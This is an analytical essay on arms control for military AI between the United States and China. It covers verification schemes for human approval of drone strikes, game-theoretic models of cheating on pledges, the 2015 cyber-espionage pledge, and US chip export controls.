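Nuclear inspections work even though a reactor that generates electricity can also produce material for a bomb. Inspectors need close access to the reactor, but that access reveals little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal their nuclear industry's secrets, but they raised no concerns about their other defences.

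Satellites had neither advantage. The superpowers tried and failed three times between 1978 and 1989 to ban anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, so the Soviets asked to include the US Space Shuttle in the ban. The Americans refused but couldn't find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. By then both armed forces and many businesses relied on satellites, and the Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that letting the Soviets inspect them could create "an unacceptable risk". Some historians blame the failure on worsening relations, but Vaynman and Volpe note that the first talks had stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. The two governments signed a treaty limiting missiles that same year.

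The two studies disagree about why missile limits became possible, even though Jane Vaynman co-wrote both. A proposed freeze on missiles failed in 1964, but similar limits succeeded in the 1970s. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe argue that missiles had become easier to tell apart from space rockets, because the superpowers had moved missiles into underground silos while space rockets grew larger and still flew from well-known launch sites. If better satellites made the limits possible, governments could wait for better ways to monitor AI, but if the missiles' distinct appearance did, governments would have to make military AI look different from civilian AI. The Pentagon is instead making the two more alike by adopting commercial models as fast as it can.

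Vaynman and Volpe put AI in the same "dead zone" as satellites and expect efforts to control its military uses to fail. This is a forecast, because AI wasn't among the 24 technologies they graded. The pattern behind it rests on their own grading and on small groups, with only two technologies in the easiest category and five in the dead zone. Factors other than technology also influence agreements. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty from domestic political change, such as a new leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network.

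Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules about behaviour for technologies in the dead zone, since states can check behaviour by observing its effects. They accept that a state would discover a violation only after the damage was done. The Shenzhen pledge is a rule about behaviour, but human involvement may leave no visible effect, because a building hit by a drone looks the same whether or not somebody approved the strike.

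### Proof after an attack

Gubrud and Altmann designed a way to create the missing evidence. Their scheme would apply to armed drones and other remotely operated weapons under a treaty that required a person to choose each target:

1. When an operator selects a target and orders an attack, the control station records what he saw, the commands he gave, a video of his hands on the controls, and codes identifying him and his commander.
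2. A computer converts this record into a hash, a short code that wouldn't match if anyone later altered the record. Nobody can reconstruct the record from the hash.
3. A tamper-proof device on the control station stores the hash with the exact time. They call it a glass box because its design would be public.
4. The control station sends the hash to another glass box on the weapon, which also notes when the weapon fires. If the order came first and both boxes hold the same hash, the weapon was in contact with that station.
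5. Inspectors from an international organisation regularly collect the hashes, while the state keeps the records.
6. If an attack looks suspicious, the organisation asks for the record, computes its hash again and compares the two.

Asking for a record of an attack would reveal little to an enemy. Altmann suggests waiting months, though probably not much more than a year, so that the record would no longer matter to the fighting. He expects the extra cost to be negligible, because armed forces already record remote attacks and the necessary software exists. The record would also show how long the operator looked at the target, which would help distinguish a real decision from a hurried click.

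The scheme has serious gaps, however. It works only for weapons that carry the boxes, and a state could hide others. A matching hash proves that nobody changed the record after the computer sealed it, but not that the record was true, since a military could feed the system a fake video of an operator. Altmann himself calls for a systematic study of cheating.

Many cheap drones destroy themselves when they attack, so Altmann would have them send their data back just beforehand. A drone whose radio link was jammed couldn't do this, so the scheme would fail in the conditions that make autonomy most useful.

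The scheme also doesn't cover a pilot who bombs a building on an AI-generated target list. Gubrud and Altmann would require commanders to have enough information to judge a target without relying on a machine's assessment. Neither government is likely to accept that standard, because it would rule out much of what Maven is for.

### Chips, factories and spies

Recent work on verification mostly concerns the development of large models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Brundage, 2025) describes six ways to check compliance with rules on AI that uses thousands of high-end chips. One relies on security features built into the chips, and two on monitoring devices attached to them. The other three depend on people, for example through programmes that protect whistleblowers. The methods are largely independent, so a cheating government would have to defeat several at once. States could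 eventually use them to verify compliance with confidence, but only after significant research progress.

Yonadav Shavit, an American computer scientist, proposed one such method in 2023. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training, and the developer would keep records of the training. Inspectors could then check whether the training described in the records would have produced the snapshot.

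These methods would help verify an agreement not to train models above a certain size, or an agreement to test models before release. They would help less in checking how armies use AI. Inspectors might confirm that a company had trained and tested a model as it claimed, without learning that an army later used the model to choose targets. Millions of people used Claude for civilian work while it was also part of Maven. Weapons may also need very little computing power. An agreement about thousands of chips would not cover the small computer in the Zaporizhzhia drone.

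*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates inspecting military factories for especially powerful new weapons as highly feasible within two to four years. According to the paper, a lack of political will and the loss of privacy would probably be large barriers, and inspectors may struggle to find weapons nobody has yet imagined. The paper also includes monitoring the production of robots and their parts. A count of drones would be useful, but it wouldn't show how many can attack without human approval.

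For now, each government can check the other's compliance only through its own intelligence services and published sources. These can sometimes show that a weapon is acting autonomously. The signs Altmann lists include reactions too fast for a person and swarms that split into more groups than the available operators could control. If a drone keeps chasing a moving target while its radio link is jammed, its own software is probably steering it. But most of this evidence would appear only in combat. In peacetime, China can learn more about American policy than the United States can learn about Chinese policy, because the Pentagon publishes its directive on autonomous weapons and federal auditors report on its AI projects. But even complete knowledge of a country's policy would not show what its operators do in wartime.

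### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

The United States and China have already tried limiting their behaviour through a pledge without inspectors. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of trade secrets by hacking if the aim was to give companies a competitive advantage (quoted in Conventus Law, 2015). The pledge didn't cover spying for national security. *U.S.-China Cyber Agreement* (Rennack and Theohary) lists three accompanying promises: to promptly answer requests for help with malicious hacking, to promote international norms, and to hold a high-level dialogue.

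Private security firms could check compliance with the pledge better than diplomats because they worked inside the victims' networks. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) counted 262 successful break-ins, 182 of them on American networks, between early 2013 and mid-2016 by 72 groups that the US company suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese interests. The monthly number of break-ins began to fall in mid-2014. Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016), a Reuters report, put the drop at 90 per cent in two years and said that security executives and government advisers thought China appeared to be keeping its promise.

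FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) compared the 13 groups that had broken into companies since September 2015 with the 60 to 70 that researchers had tracked in 2013. This may exaggerate the fall, since researchers could track a group without catching it inside a company. FireEye, which reported the decline, also saw only part of the activity, mainly through its own customers. But it made its money protecting companies from hackers, so it had little commercial reason to report a decline. Three weeks after the pledge, however, its competitor CrowdStrike said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies.

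The main difficulty with crediting the pledge is that Chinese cyberattacks had begun to fall more than a year earlier. FireEye attributed the fall to several causes. Xi was bringing the armed forces' hackers under central control and punishing officials who used state resources for private ends. Published investigations had exposed Chinese hacking units since 2013. Washington had charged five PLA officers with commercial espionage in May 2014 and was considering sanctions just before Xi's visit. Segal (2016), in *Cyber Week in Review*, therefore rejected the idea that the figures proved the deal was working. John Carlin, who had led the Justice Department's work against economic espionage, pointed to the 2014 charges to explain the fall, according to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*.

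The timing of the decline fits the charges better than the pledge, though the pledge may have helped keep the numbers low. Chinese hackers may also have become harder to catch. FireEye described the remaining threat as smaller but "more focused, calculated", which would fit both a real decline and better concealment.

By 2018 American officials had changed their view. In November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the limits of the agreement but that attacks had fallen sharply since 2015. In December the Justice Department charged two hackers it linked to China's Ministry of State Security, and the deputy attorney general said their campaign violated China's commitment. Beijing denied the accusation. American officials had some evidence of a violation, but they also had a motive to announce one, because the two countries were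 by then in a trade war that Washington justified partly by Chinese theft of technology.

Even full knowledge of a break-in might not have shown whether it violated the pledge, because that depended on the thief's purpose. FireEye found Chinese groups collecting files on navigation technology, which could help an army or a company, and it couldn't tell which they were meant to help without knowing how the thieves used them. It also doubted that the government directed all 72 groups to the same degree. Someone investigating a drone strike under the Shenzhen pledge would have a similar problem and less evidence, because a hacked company can examine its own computers, while the attacker keeps the record of who approved a strike.

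### Which promises could be checked

The table shows what each side could learn about the other's compliance with the existing US-China commitments from its own intelligence and public sources alone.

| Commitment | What the other side could learn | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| AI Dialogue | Whether meetings take place | Whether officials speak frankly |
| Incident channel | Whether messages get through and how fast replies come | Incidents that only the responsible side knows about |
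| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Published policy and law, plus whatever spies find | How the launch system works |
| Prudent and responsible development of military AI | Little, because the promise sets no standard | Almost everything |
| Human involvement in military decisions | Some signs of autonomy in combat | Whether a person approved an attack, and how carefully |

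Only the commitments to talk can be checked reliably. The 2015 arrangement included a dialogue that was to meet twice a year to review how promptly and how well each side had answered the other's requests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit*. A shared log of alerts and replies would allow the incident channel to include a similar review for AI incidents, though neither side could log an incident it never heard about.

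The Lima pledge is much harder to check. States can accept nuclear inspections at power stations because the inspections reveal little else, but inspectors who understood a launch system might also learn how to disable it. Such systems can also stay secret for years. The Soviet Union began operating Perimeter in the mid-1980s, and the Western public learned of it only in 1993. Outsiders could not have confirmed whether it left the last decision to people.

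The narrowest wording for Shenzhen, on launching a "major military operation", would rarely need checking because neither government is likely to break it. The broader versions would need something like the sealed records. Altmann thinks states could use these voluntarily before any treaty, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes. The Pentagon and the PLA could begin with drones in training exercises, where the records would reveal less than in combat. They would still have to agree on an intermediary, which may be harder than building the boxes.

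## When each side gains by keeping its word

A pledge can hold even if some violations go undetected, as long as each government catches enough that the other expects to lose by cheating. How many it must catch depends on how much a cheater would gain. Game theorists study this problem with repeated games, in which the same players face the same choice again and again, so each can respond later to what the other does now.

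### A game between two rivals

Suppose the United States and China have each promised to give up something that would help their armed forces. In each period, such as a year, each government either keeps the promise or secretly breaks it. If both keep it, each receives R, the payoff from mutual restraint. If only one cheats, the cheater receives T and the other side receives the lowest payoff of all. If both abandon the promise and race openly, each receives P. A payoff covers everything a government cares about, including money, military advantage and the risk of war. Nobody can measure such payoffs, so the numbers below are only examples.

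The game also depends on δ (delta), the weight a government gives to the next period. With δ = 0.9, a benefit next year is worth nine-tenths of the same benefit today. The other quantity is q, the chance that the rival detects cheating in a given period. If the rival detects it, both sides race openly in every later period. If not, restraint continues.

A government that cheats for one period gains T − R at once. With probability q, it then loses R − P in every later period. The loss in the next period is worth δ(R − P) today, the loss in the one after that δ²(R − P), and so on, which adds up to δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). Cheating doesn't pay if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

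qδ(R − P)/(1 − δ) ≥ T − R

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives a tidier form:

δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)

The same condition applies to a government that plans to keep cheating until its rival notices, because it takes the same gamble in every period.

With R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9, each side loses 2 per period from permanent racing, a loss worth 18 today. If T = 5, cheating gains 2, so the chance of detection, q, must be at least 2/18, or 0.11. If T = 15, cheating gains 12 and q must be at least 0.67. Above T = 21, even certain detection wouldn't deter a cheater. If T is below 3, cheating yields less than restraint, and the pledge holds without detection.

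These results depend strongly on patience. With T = 5 but δ = 0.5, the pledge holds only if detection is certain. A leader who expects a war soon, or expects his successor to drop the deal, might discount the future about that heavily.

Even when each government gains by keeping its word as long as the other does, both will race if each expects the other to cheat. Neither gains by stopping alone. A public statement like the one from Lima can therefore help even without any means of enforcement, because it gives each side some reason to expect restraint from the other.

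In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) analyses a related game about a joint pause in developing the most advanced AI. A government that catches a cheater in time can restart its own programme and remove the cheater's advantage. With his example payoffs, a 32 per cent chance of catching the cheater within 12 months is enough to deter cheating. In his model, an agreement also fails if the monitoring it needs costs more than either side gains from cooperating.

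In Gan's game, the agreement needs more monitoring over time because both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a secret programme could catch up with the leader faster. The time left to respond falls from 12 months at the start to less than six after two years, and the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months. Gan chose the payoffs himself and admits that he has no evidence for some of them, so the dates are only illustrative. But the same problem would arise in any deal under which the ability to cheat keeps growing. A drone swarm that needs only a software change to attack without approval is a similar case, because every drone a country builds makes a sudden violation more valuable.

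### False alarms, decisive leads and other countries

In this game, neither side ever makes a false accusation. The same is true in Coe and Vaynman's model of why arms control is rare, where the watching state may miss cheating but never mistakes compliance for cheating. With military AI, such mistakes seem likely. For example, a drone that keeps flying after its radio link fails may look autonomous when it is only following its last order.

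Let f be the chance in each period that a government wrongly concludes that a compliant rival has cheated. The condition becomes δ(q − f)(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ + δf)(T − R). If f is 5 per cent, restraint collapses by accident after 20 periods on average, so each side expects to gain less from future restraint. With T = 5, q then has to be at least 0.21 instead of 0.11. With T = 15, no level of detection is enough. If f is only 1 per cent, restraint can hold at T = 15, but q has to be at least 0.74.

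The case for the incident channel is stronger than its modest purpose suggests, because other agreements are easier to keep if an explanation from Washington or Beijing can clear up a false alarm.

In the Second World War, Hitler at first refrained from ordering attacks on British cities because he feared that Britain would respond in kind, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022). That restraint ended after German bombers hit central London by mistake at night and Britain retaliated.

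Permanent punishment is also harsher than governments' usual response. In 1983 American satellites spotted a Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Washington complained for years but stayed in the treaty, and Moscow admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. A milder response does less damage after a false alarm, but it also deters less. If both sides raced for only five periods and then tried again, q would have to be 0.27 with T = 5, even without false alarms.

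A cheater might also win before anyone could punish it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines this risk with a simple model of an AI race that could end in catastrophe for both sides. In this model, the most stable agreement is the one that least increases the first defector's chance of winning. The paper concludes that verification would probably make an agreement more stable by making it harder for a defector to build a large lead.

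Drones probably don't offer such a lead in peacetime, because rivals copy them, as the United States copied Iran's Shahed. But in a war lasting a few weeks, an advantage that the enemy would need months to copy could decide the outcome.

Restraint between the US and China also depends on other countries. Russia already uses drones that pick their own targets, and it opposed binding rules in Geneva. If Russian weapons made restraint less valuable to the US and China, so that R fell from 3 to 2, q would have to rise from 0.11 to 0.33 with T = 5. Scharre and Lamberth find that agreements are easier when few states have to take part, which helps explain why several US-Soviet treaties succeeded. AI is spreading to far more countries than long-range missiles did.

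### Sorting the pledges by temptation

The table applies the game to the US-China pledges and to a possible limit on autonomous weapons, again with R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.9. The values of T are guesses meant only to rank the temptations by size.

| Pledge | What a cheater would gain | Example of T | Lowest q that deters cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Very little, at a higher risk of accidental war | 2 | 0 |
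| No "major military operation" launched without a human | Very little | 2 | 0 |
| Warnings of AI incidents | Secrecy and less embarrassment | 3.5 | 0.03 |
| Limits on autonomous weapons | An advantage in combat, especially when the enemy jams radio links | 15 | 0.67 |

Each government would probably keep a human in charge of nuclear launch even if the other didn't. Secretly breaking a promise to do so would be especially pointless if the aim was to deter an attack, because an automatic retaliation system can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. Even the Soviet Union's secret Perimeter system probably left the final decision to officers.

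This explains why the Lima pledge can survive without inspectors, and why it's a poor guide to other deals. Jake Sullivan later conceded that the pledge may sound like an easy win (2026, in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*). McGuire led policy on AI and China at Biden's National Security Council. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, he calls nuclear use "likely a class of one" because he sees no other military capability for which both countries would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

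Each side would probably also gain by keeping a few other agreements. The narrowest wording of the Shenzhen pledge is one of them, so Bessent could fairly say that this version has nothing to do with competition. Neither government would gain from letting terrorists use AI to build a biological weapon, and Tsinghua CISS considers misuse by non-state groups the clearest area for early cooperation. But working together against such groups wouldn't limit either military, and it could require each side to reveal what it knows about dangerous models.

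A government that hides an AI incident avoids embarrassment and keeps a weakness secret, but these gains are usually small. The victim will often notice the damage anyway, so the chance of detection may well be above the 3 per cent in the table. But the victim can't easily tell whether the other government knew and stayed silent. The temptation to hide an incident would be larger if the faulty system belonged to the Pentagon or the PLA.

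Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, reach a similar view from experience. They find that Washington and Beijing can keep talks going when meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides see a benefit. Their model is the agreement behind the maritime safety talks. When China openly cancelled a round of those talks in 2022, it gained a way to show anger, a benefit that the game leaves out.

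Limits on autonomous weapons are much harder to sustain. T is largest in war, when δ is probably lowest, because enemy jamming makes autonomy valuable. With T = 15 and δ = 0.7, an agreement would fail even if violations were certain to be detected. Detection would also be unlikely, since most violations leave no visible trace.

The rules on submarine warfare are a close precedent. By 1936 the main naval powers had accepted that a submarine must get a merchant ship's crew to safety before sinking the ship, which generally meant surfacing and becoming an easy target. Yet the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Scharre and Lamberth attribute such failures to how hard the rules were to obey in combat. A rule requiring a person to approve each drone strike would likewise be hardest to obey in the middle of a battle.

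Poison gas is the best evidence that states can hold back from using a weapon with some military value. It forces the enemy to fight in masks, yet states have mostly refrained from using it. Nazi Germany killed civilians with gas on a vast scale but never used it against powers that could respond in kind. Fear of reprisal worked partly because troops know at once when an enemy has used gas, whereas they can't tell at once whether a person approved a drone strike.

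Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting weapons and behavior that a rival can observe. States could ban all small armed drones, whether or not they are autonomous, or agree on how uncrewed ships should behave near other vessels. The Pentagon is asking for tens of billions of dollars for drones, so the temptation to break a ban on small armed ones would be very strong. Both navies would give up much less by following rules for uncrewed ships, and each could see whether the other was complying.

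### Is AI arms control feasible?

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison made the best-known case for such agreements in the American magazine Foreign Affairs (Kissinger and Allison (2023), *The Path to AI Arms Control*). They argued that even deadly rivals can find "islands of shared interests". While still competing for nuclear superiority, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance, stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere and worked to keep other states from getting the bomb. Kissinger and Allison wanted Biden and Xi to discuss the dangers of AI in private, with advice from scientists of both countries.

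They didn't think the two powers would stop developing AI, because, they wrote, no great power has ever forgone a technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. In the game, T is therefore very large for anything that might decide a war. Their Cold War examples fit the game well, because neither superpower gained much by spreading nuclear weapons, and satellites could count missile launchers. They acknowledged that AI is much harder to observe, which weakens the comparison with limits on missiles.

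Timing has also weakened their case. They said restraints had to come before states built AI into their security systems, but by 2026 Maven was choosing targets in a war and PLA units were asking suppliers for DeepSeek.

Scharre and Lamberth are more cautious and more specific. They ask whether a limit is desirable, because a weapon's horrors outweigh its military value, and whether it is feasible. Feasibility depends on whether the rule is clear, whether states are able to obey it, whether compliance can be checked, and how many states must take part. Military value matters most. Popes banned the use of crossbows against Christians in 1097 and 1139, but because the weapon was effective, it was in wide use by the end of the twelfth century.

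They also find that simple bans usually last longer than rules allowing a weapon in some circumstances. Complicated US-Soviet treaties are an exception, which they attribute to the small number of parties and to the limits applying in peacetime. A Shenzhen-style limit on autonomous weapons would also have two parties, but it would restrict use in war, so it would lose much of the advantage those treaties had.

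Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, counts more than a dozen nuclear agreements with verification requirements. In all other fields since the Second World War, he finds only two major ones, on chemical weapons and on conventional forces in Europe, and states have abandoned the one on conventional forces. A verified deal on military AI would therefore be unusual, though not unprecedented.

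For this reason, many specialists prefer confidence-building measures. Neither country knows how much military advantage AI will bring, which makes both reluctant to accept limits now, according to War on the Rocks. According to Lawfare, governments also like non-binding measures because treaties have become hard to conclude and maintain, and because a US president doesn't need Congress to approve them. Such measures have a small T, so in the game they have a good chance of lasting. CNAS, where Scharre works, recommends them but doesn't claim they would solve everything, so a person can consistently support modest steps now and limits later.

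### Do talks help China?

Dodge and Hochberg argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake* (2026) that AI arms control would harm the United States. They say American law would make US companies obey an agreement, while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese companies didn't. They add that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up.

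These two arguments conflict. If China benefits more than the United States from a joint slowdown, it also has more to lose when the slowdown ends. With T = 5 and R raised from 3 to 4 for China alone, q would have to be only 0.04. China would still cheat if it thought Washington would never notice or never react, which is what Dodge and Hochberg expect. One of their precedents, Germany after the Treaty of Versailles, supports them, because the Allies discovered much of Germany's secret rearmament and did little about it. If a country caught half of all violations but acted on only one in five of those, the effective q would be 0.1, just under the 0.11 needed.

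The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which Fujimoto and Benz compare to AI because the convention has no means of verification, also supports their argument. The United States had already given up its biological weapons in 1969, judging that it didn't need them. With q close to zero, it kept the treaty because it wasn't tempted to break it, while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme.

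But the present US-China pledges don't slow either country down, and US courts couldn't enforce them against the Pentagon. If China broke the Lima pledge, the United States would face a serious new danger, but it wouldn't have given up anything it wanted. The objection has much more force against a future limit on autonomous weapons, because the United States would have to give up something it wants and would find it hard to check whether China was complying.

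McGuire shares the suspicion but favours talks. He complains that China sent diplomats to the 2024 Geneva talks, while the United States sent technical experts. He thinks China would keep an agreement only if it feared being caught and punished for breaking it. He therefore wants narrow talks on safety, along with "maximum pressure" to widen the American lead from about eight months to 18 or 24 months.

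Gan's results partly support him. In Gan's game, a follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. An agreement is therefore easier to police when one side is clearly ahead. But Gan also finds that the follower is more tempted to cheat if a race would give the leader more than an equal share of control.

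McGuire's plan also has a problem on the American side, because the further ahead Washington was, the better it would expect to do in an open race and the less it would gain from restraint. If P rose from 1 to 2.5 for the United States, with T = 5, q would have to be 0.44. By then, China might sincerely want a deal while Washington saw no reason to offer one.

### Arguments from Beijing

Chinese officials present restraint as the duty of strong countries, as in the 2025 white paper on arms control. A country that is behind would say this whether it wanted restraint or hoped to slow its rival, so such statements alone can't settle the argument between McGuire and Beijing. McGuire also cites leading PLA strategists who describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and who believe that Soviet concessions contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Officers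 who think this way would put a low value on R.

Chinese scholars emphasise the dangers both countries share. In Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a participant in the expert talks reports that many specialists on both sides have similar fears about AI, whatever their politics, and that some risks are too large for one country to handle. These specialists don't control the armed forces, but if leaders came to agree with them, open racing would look worse to those leaders, which would lower P and make cooperation easier.

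Xiao, who wants the two countries to move beyond the security dilemma, quotes Melanie Sisson's point that there is no widely accepted way to estimate how likely an AI-powered military crisis is. Neither government therefore knows how bad racing would be, and each can pick the estimate that suits its existing policy. Coe and Vaynman would reply that rivals don't need to trust each other or share aims if they can detect cheating and respond to it. But if two countries can't check most of each other's military AI, they would still need some trust.

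A serious scare could change the estimates. McGuire points out that US-Soviet nuclear negotiations produced nothing substantive until after the Cuban missile crisis, when the two sides agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Chinese leaders have no comparable experience. If a crisis convinced both governments that racing was worth −1 instead of 1, the q needed with T = 15 would fall from 0.67 to 0.33. The false report about a Chinese ship in 2026 probably didn't have this effect in Beijing, since Chinese leaders aren't known to have felt any danger at the time.

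## Chips, trade and Taiwan in the same negotiations

US and Chinese officials are negotiating AI commitments as part of a larger bargain that also involves tariffs, minerals, computer chips and Taiwan, the self-governing island that China claims. When Bessent and He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, they were preparing possible agreements on trade, AI and other issues for the Trump-Xi summit, according to The Straits Times' *US Treasury’s Bessent and China’s He Lifeng meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit* (2026). Trump's top trade official, Jamieson Greer, joined them. Combining the issues could make a promise riskier to break, because the other side has more ways to respond. It could also let a quarrel over another issue endanger the AI talks.

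### A truce with an expiry date

In Busan in October 2025, Trump and Xi called a truce in a trade war that had briefly pushed tariffs above 100 per cent. China's leverage came mostly from rare earths, metals needed for the magnets in cars, aircraft and missiles, because it refines most of the world's supply. It restricted exports of seven of them in April 2025 and widened the restrictions that October. Under the truce, Washington lowered tariffs and Beijing paused the October measures. Trump and Xi extended the deal in September 2026, but only until 10 January 2027.

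Beijing handles gallium, germanium and antimony separately. In December 2024 it banned their export to the United States in retaliation for Biden's chip restrictions. It suspended the ban after Busan, and on 24 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 27 January, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). China makes 99 per cent of the world's primary gallium, so the ban remains a serious threat.

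Despite the suspension, Beijing still forbids exports of dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) to US military users, as Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, a US think tank, stressed the same exception in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026). Gallium is used in military radars, so China has an export control aimed at US forces, much as Washington has one aimed partly at the PLA.

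The presidents also created a Board of Trade after their May summit. It first met by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Each side is supposed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of the other's goods, but the first accounts of the Shenzhen meeting gave no start date.

Both governments describe all this as building a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". In nuclear strategy, "strategic stability" means that neither side would gain by attacking first, but the governments use it much more loosely to describe their relationship as a whole. The Chinese Foreign Ministry gave no details or timetable for the action plan the two sides agreed on in Shenzhen.

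| Item | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trade truce | Lower US tariffs; a pause in China's wider rare-earth controls | Expires 10 January 2027 |
| Chinese minerals ban | Gallium, germanium and antimony for the United States | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| Board of Trade | Tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods each way | Met once; no known start date for the cuts |
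| New US tariff | 20 per cent on Chinese goods, or 40 per cent if trade talks fail | Proposed; public hearing from 25 January 2027 |
| US rule on remote access to chips | Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad | In force since 19 November |
| AI Dialogue and incident channel | Talks, and warnings of AI incidents | No expiry date; channel not known to be open |

### What the United States sells and withholds

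Developers train and run large AI models on specialised chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. The US government barred sales of the most advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Trump then loosened them. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the revenue. Each sale needs a licence. The H200 is a generation behind Nvidia's best chips but far more powerful than the H20, which Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits.

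Chinese companies have bought few of Nvidia's H200 chips. On 20 November Bessent attributed the "paucity" of orders to China's efforts to develop competing chips, Mint reported. He expected no change in the policy on Nvidia's exports.

Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting time on them in other countries. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), data centres in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand bought large numbers of chips and sold the computing power to customers in China. US export rules restricted shipping a chip to a Chinese company but didn't clearly forbid letting that company use it remotely.

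The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, tried to close this gap with an interim rule that became public on 16 November 2026. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give more than a set amount of computing power to a company based in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo.

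BIS set the limit at 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores nearly 16,000. The limit therefore equals roughly 750 H100 or H200 chips, the figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) takes from TechCrunch.

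This would not be enough to compete with the leading laboratories, which use many thousands of chips, but it would still be useful. DeepSeek said the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2,048 chips of similar power about two months. A company renting 750 could in theory repeat the run in about five months. The rule adds up the power of linked data centres, so a customer can't simply split its order between them.

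Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until mid-February, to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the customer's parent company is American. US officials see a high risk of smuggling in these countries. BIS exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

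The rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to tell companies that its regulations didn't cover providing computing power as a service. BIS had supported a bill that would have given it authority to regulate these services, apparently because it thought it needed the bill to do so. It now argues that the practice has been illegal since 2023.

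The day after the rule became public, a spokesperson for China's Commerce Ministry said it departed from the "important consensus" between the two presidents and promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule "economic coercion". A week later, Beijing nevertheless extended its suspension of the minerals ban by two months, giving up the most obvious means of retaliation for that period.

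### The military argument for controls

The US government justifies its chip export controls partly by the risk that advanced chips would strengthen China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). The PLA buys much of its AI from civilian companies, so a chip in a commercial data centre can help train a model that a military unit later uses. An exporter can check who is buying a chip but not how every model trained on it will be used. The US therefore restricts sales to Chinese companies in general as well as to the PLA.

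Controls on advanced chips might delay a Chinese model as capable as the best American ones. The PLA could use such a model for planning, cyber operations or intelligence. The controls would do little to delay autonomous drones, because a drone that picks its own target needs only a small, cheap computer. Software for sorting satellite images also needs far less computing power than a leading language model.

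The remote-access rule works even more indirectly. The PLA is unlikely to send secret data to a Malaysian data centre with American chips. It is more likely to adapt a model that a Chinese company trained there, as its units have tried to do with DeepSeek's models.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had an obvious commercial interest in arguing in 2025 that the Chinese military wouldn't build its systems on American chips because Washington could cut off the supply. Reuters examined PLA records that year and found that military institutions were still seeking Nvidia chips, but couldn't tell whether they had obtained any after the restrictions began. A better objection to the controls is that they give China a reason to make its own chips sooner. Bessent's explanation for the few H200 orders suggests this is happening, though Beijing would probably want independence from American suppliers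 in any case.

### Whether controls and cooperation conflict

China's Foreign Ministry said the November US rule curbing China's access to AI chips was contrary to "the common understandings reached by the two sides", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*. But no published summit text includes a promise about chips, so Beijing is either relying on a private conversation or treating any new restriction as a breach of the spirit of the talks. Chinese officials had also criticized US chip policy at the 2024 Geneva talks on AI.

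If Washington uses chip controls to stay permanently ahead, Beijing may reasonably suspect that an agreement on AI restraint has the same purpose. It would then have less reason to keep the agreement.

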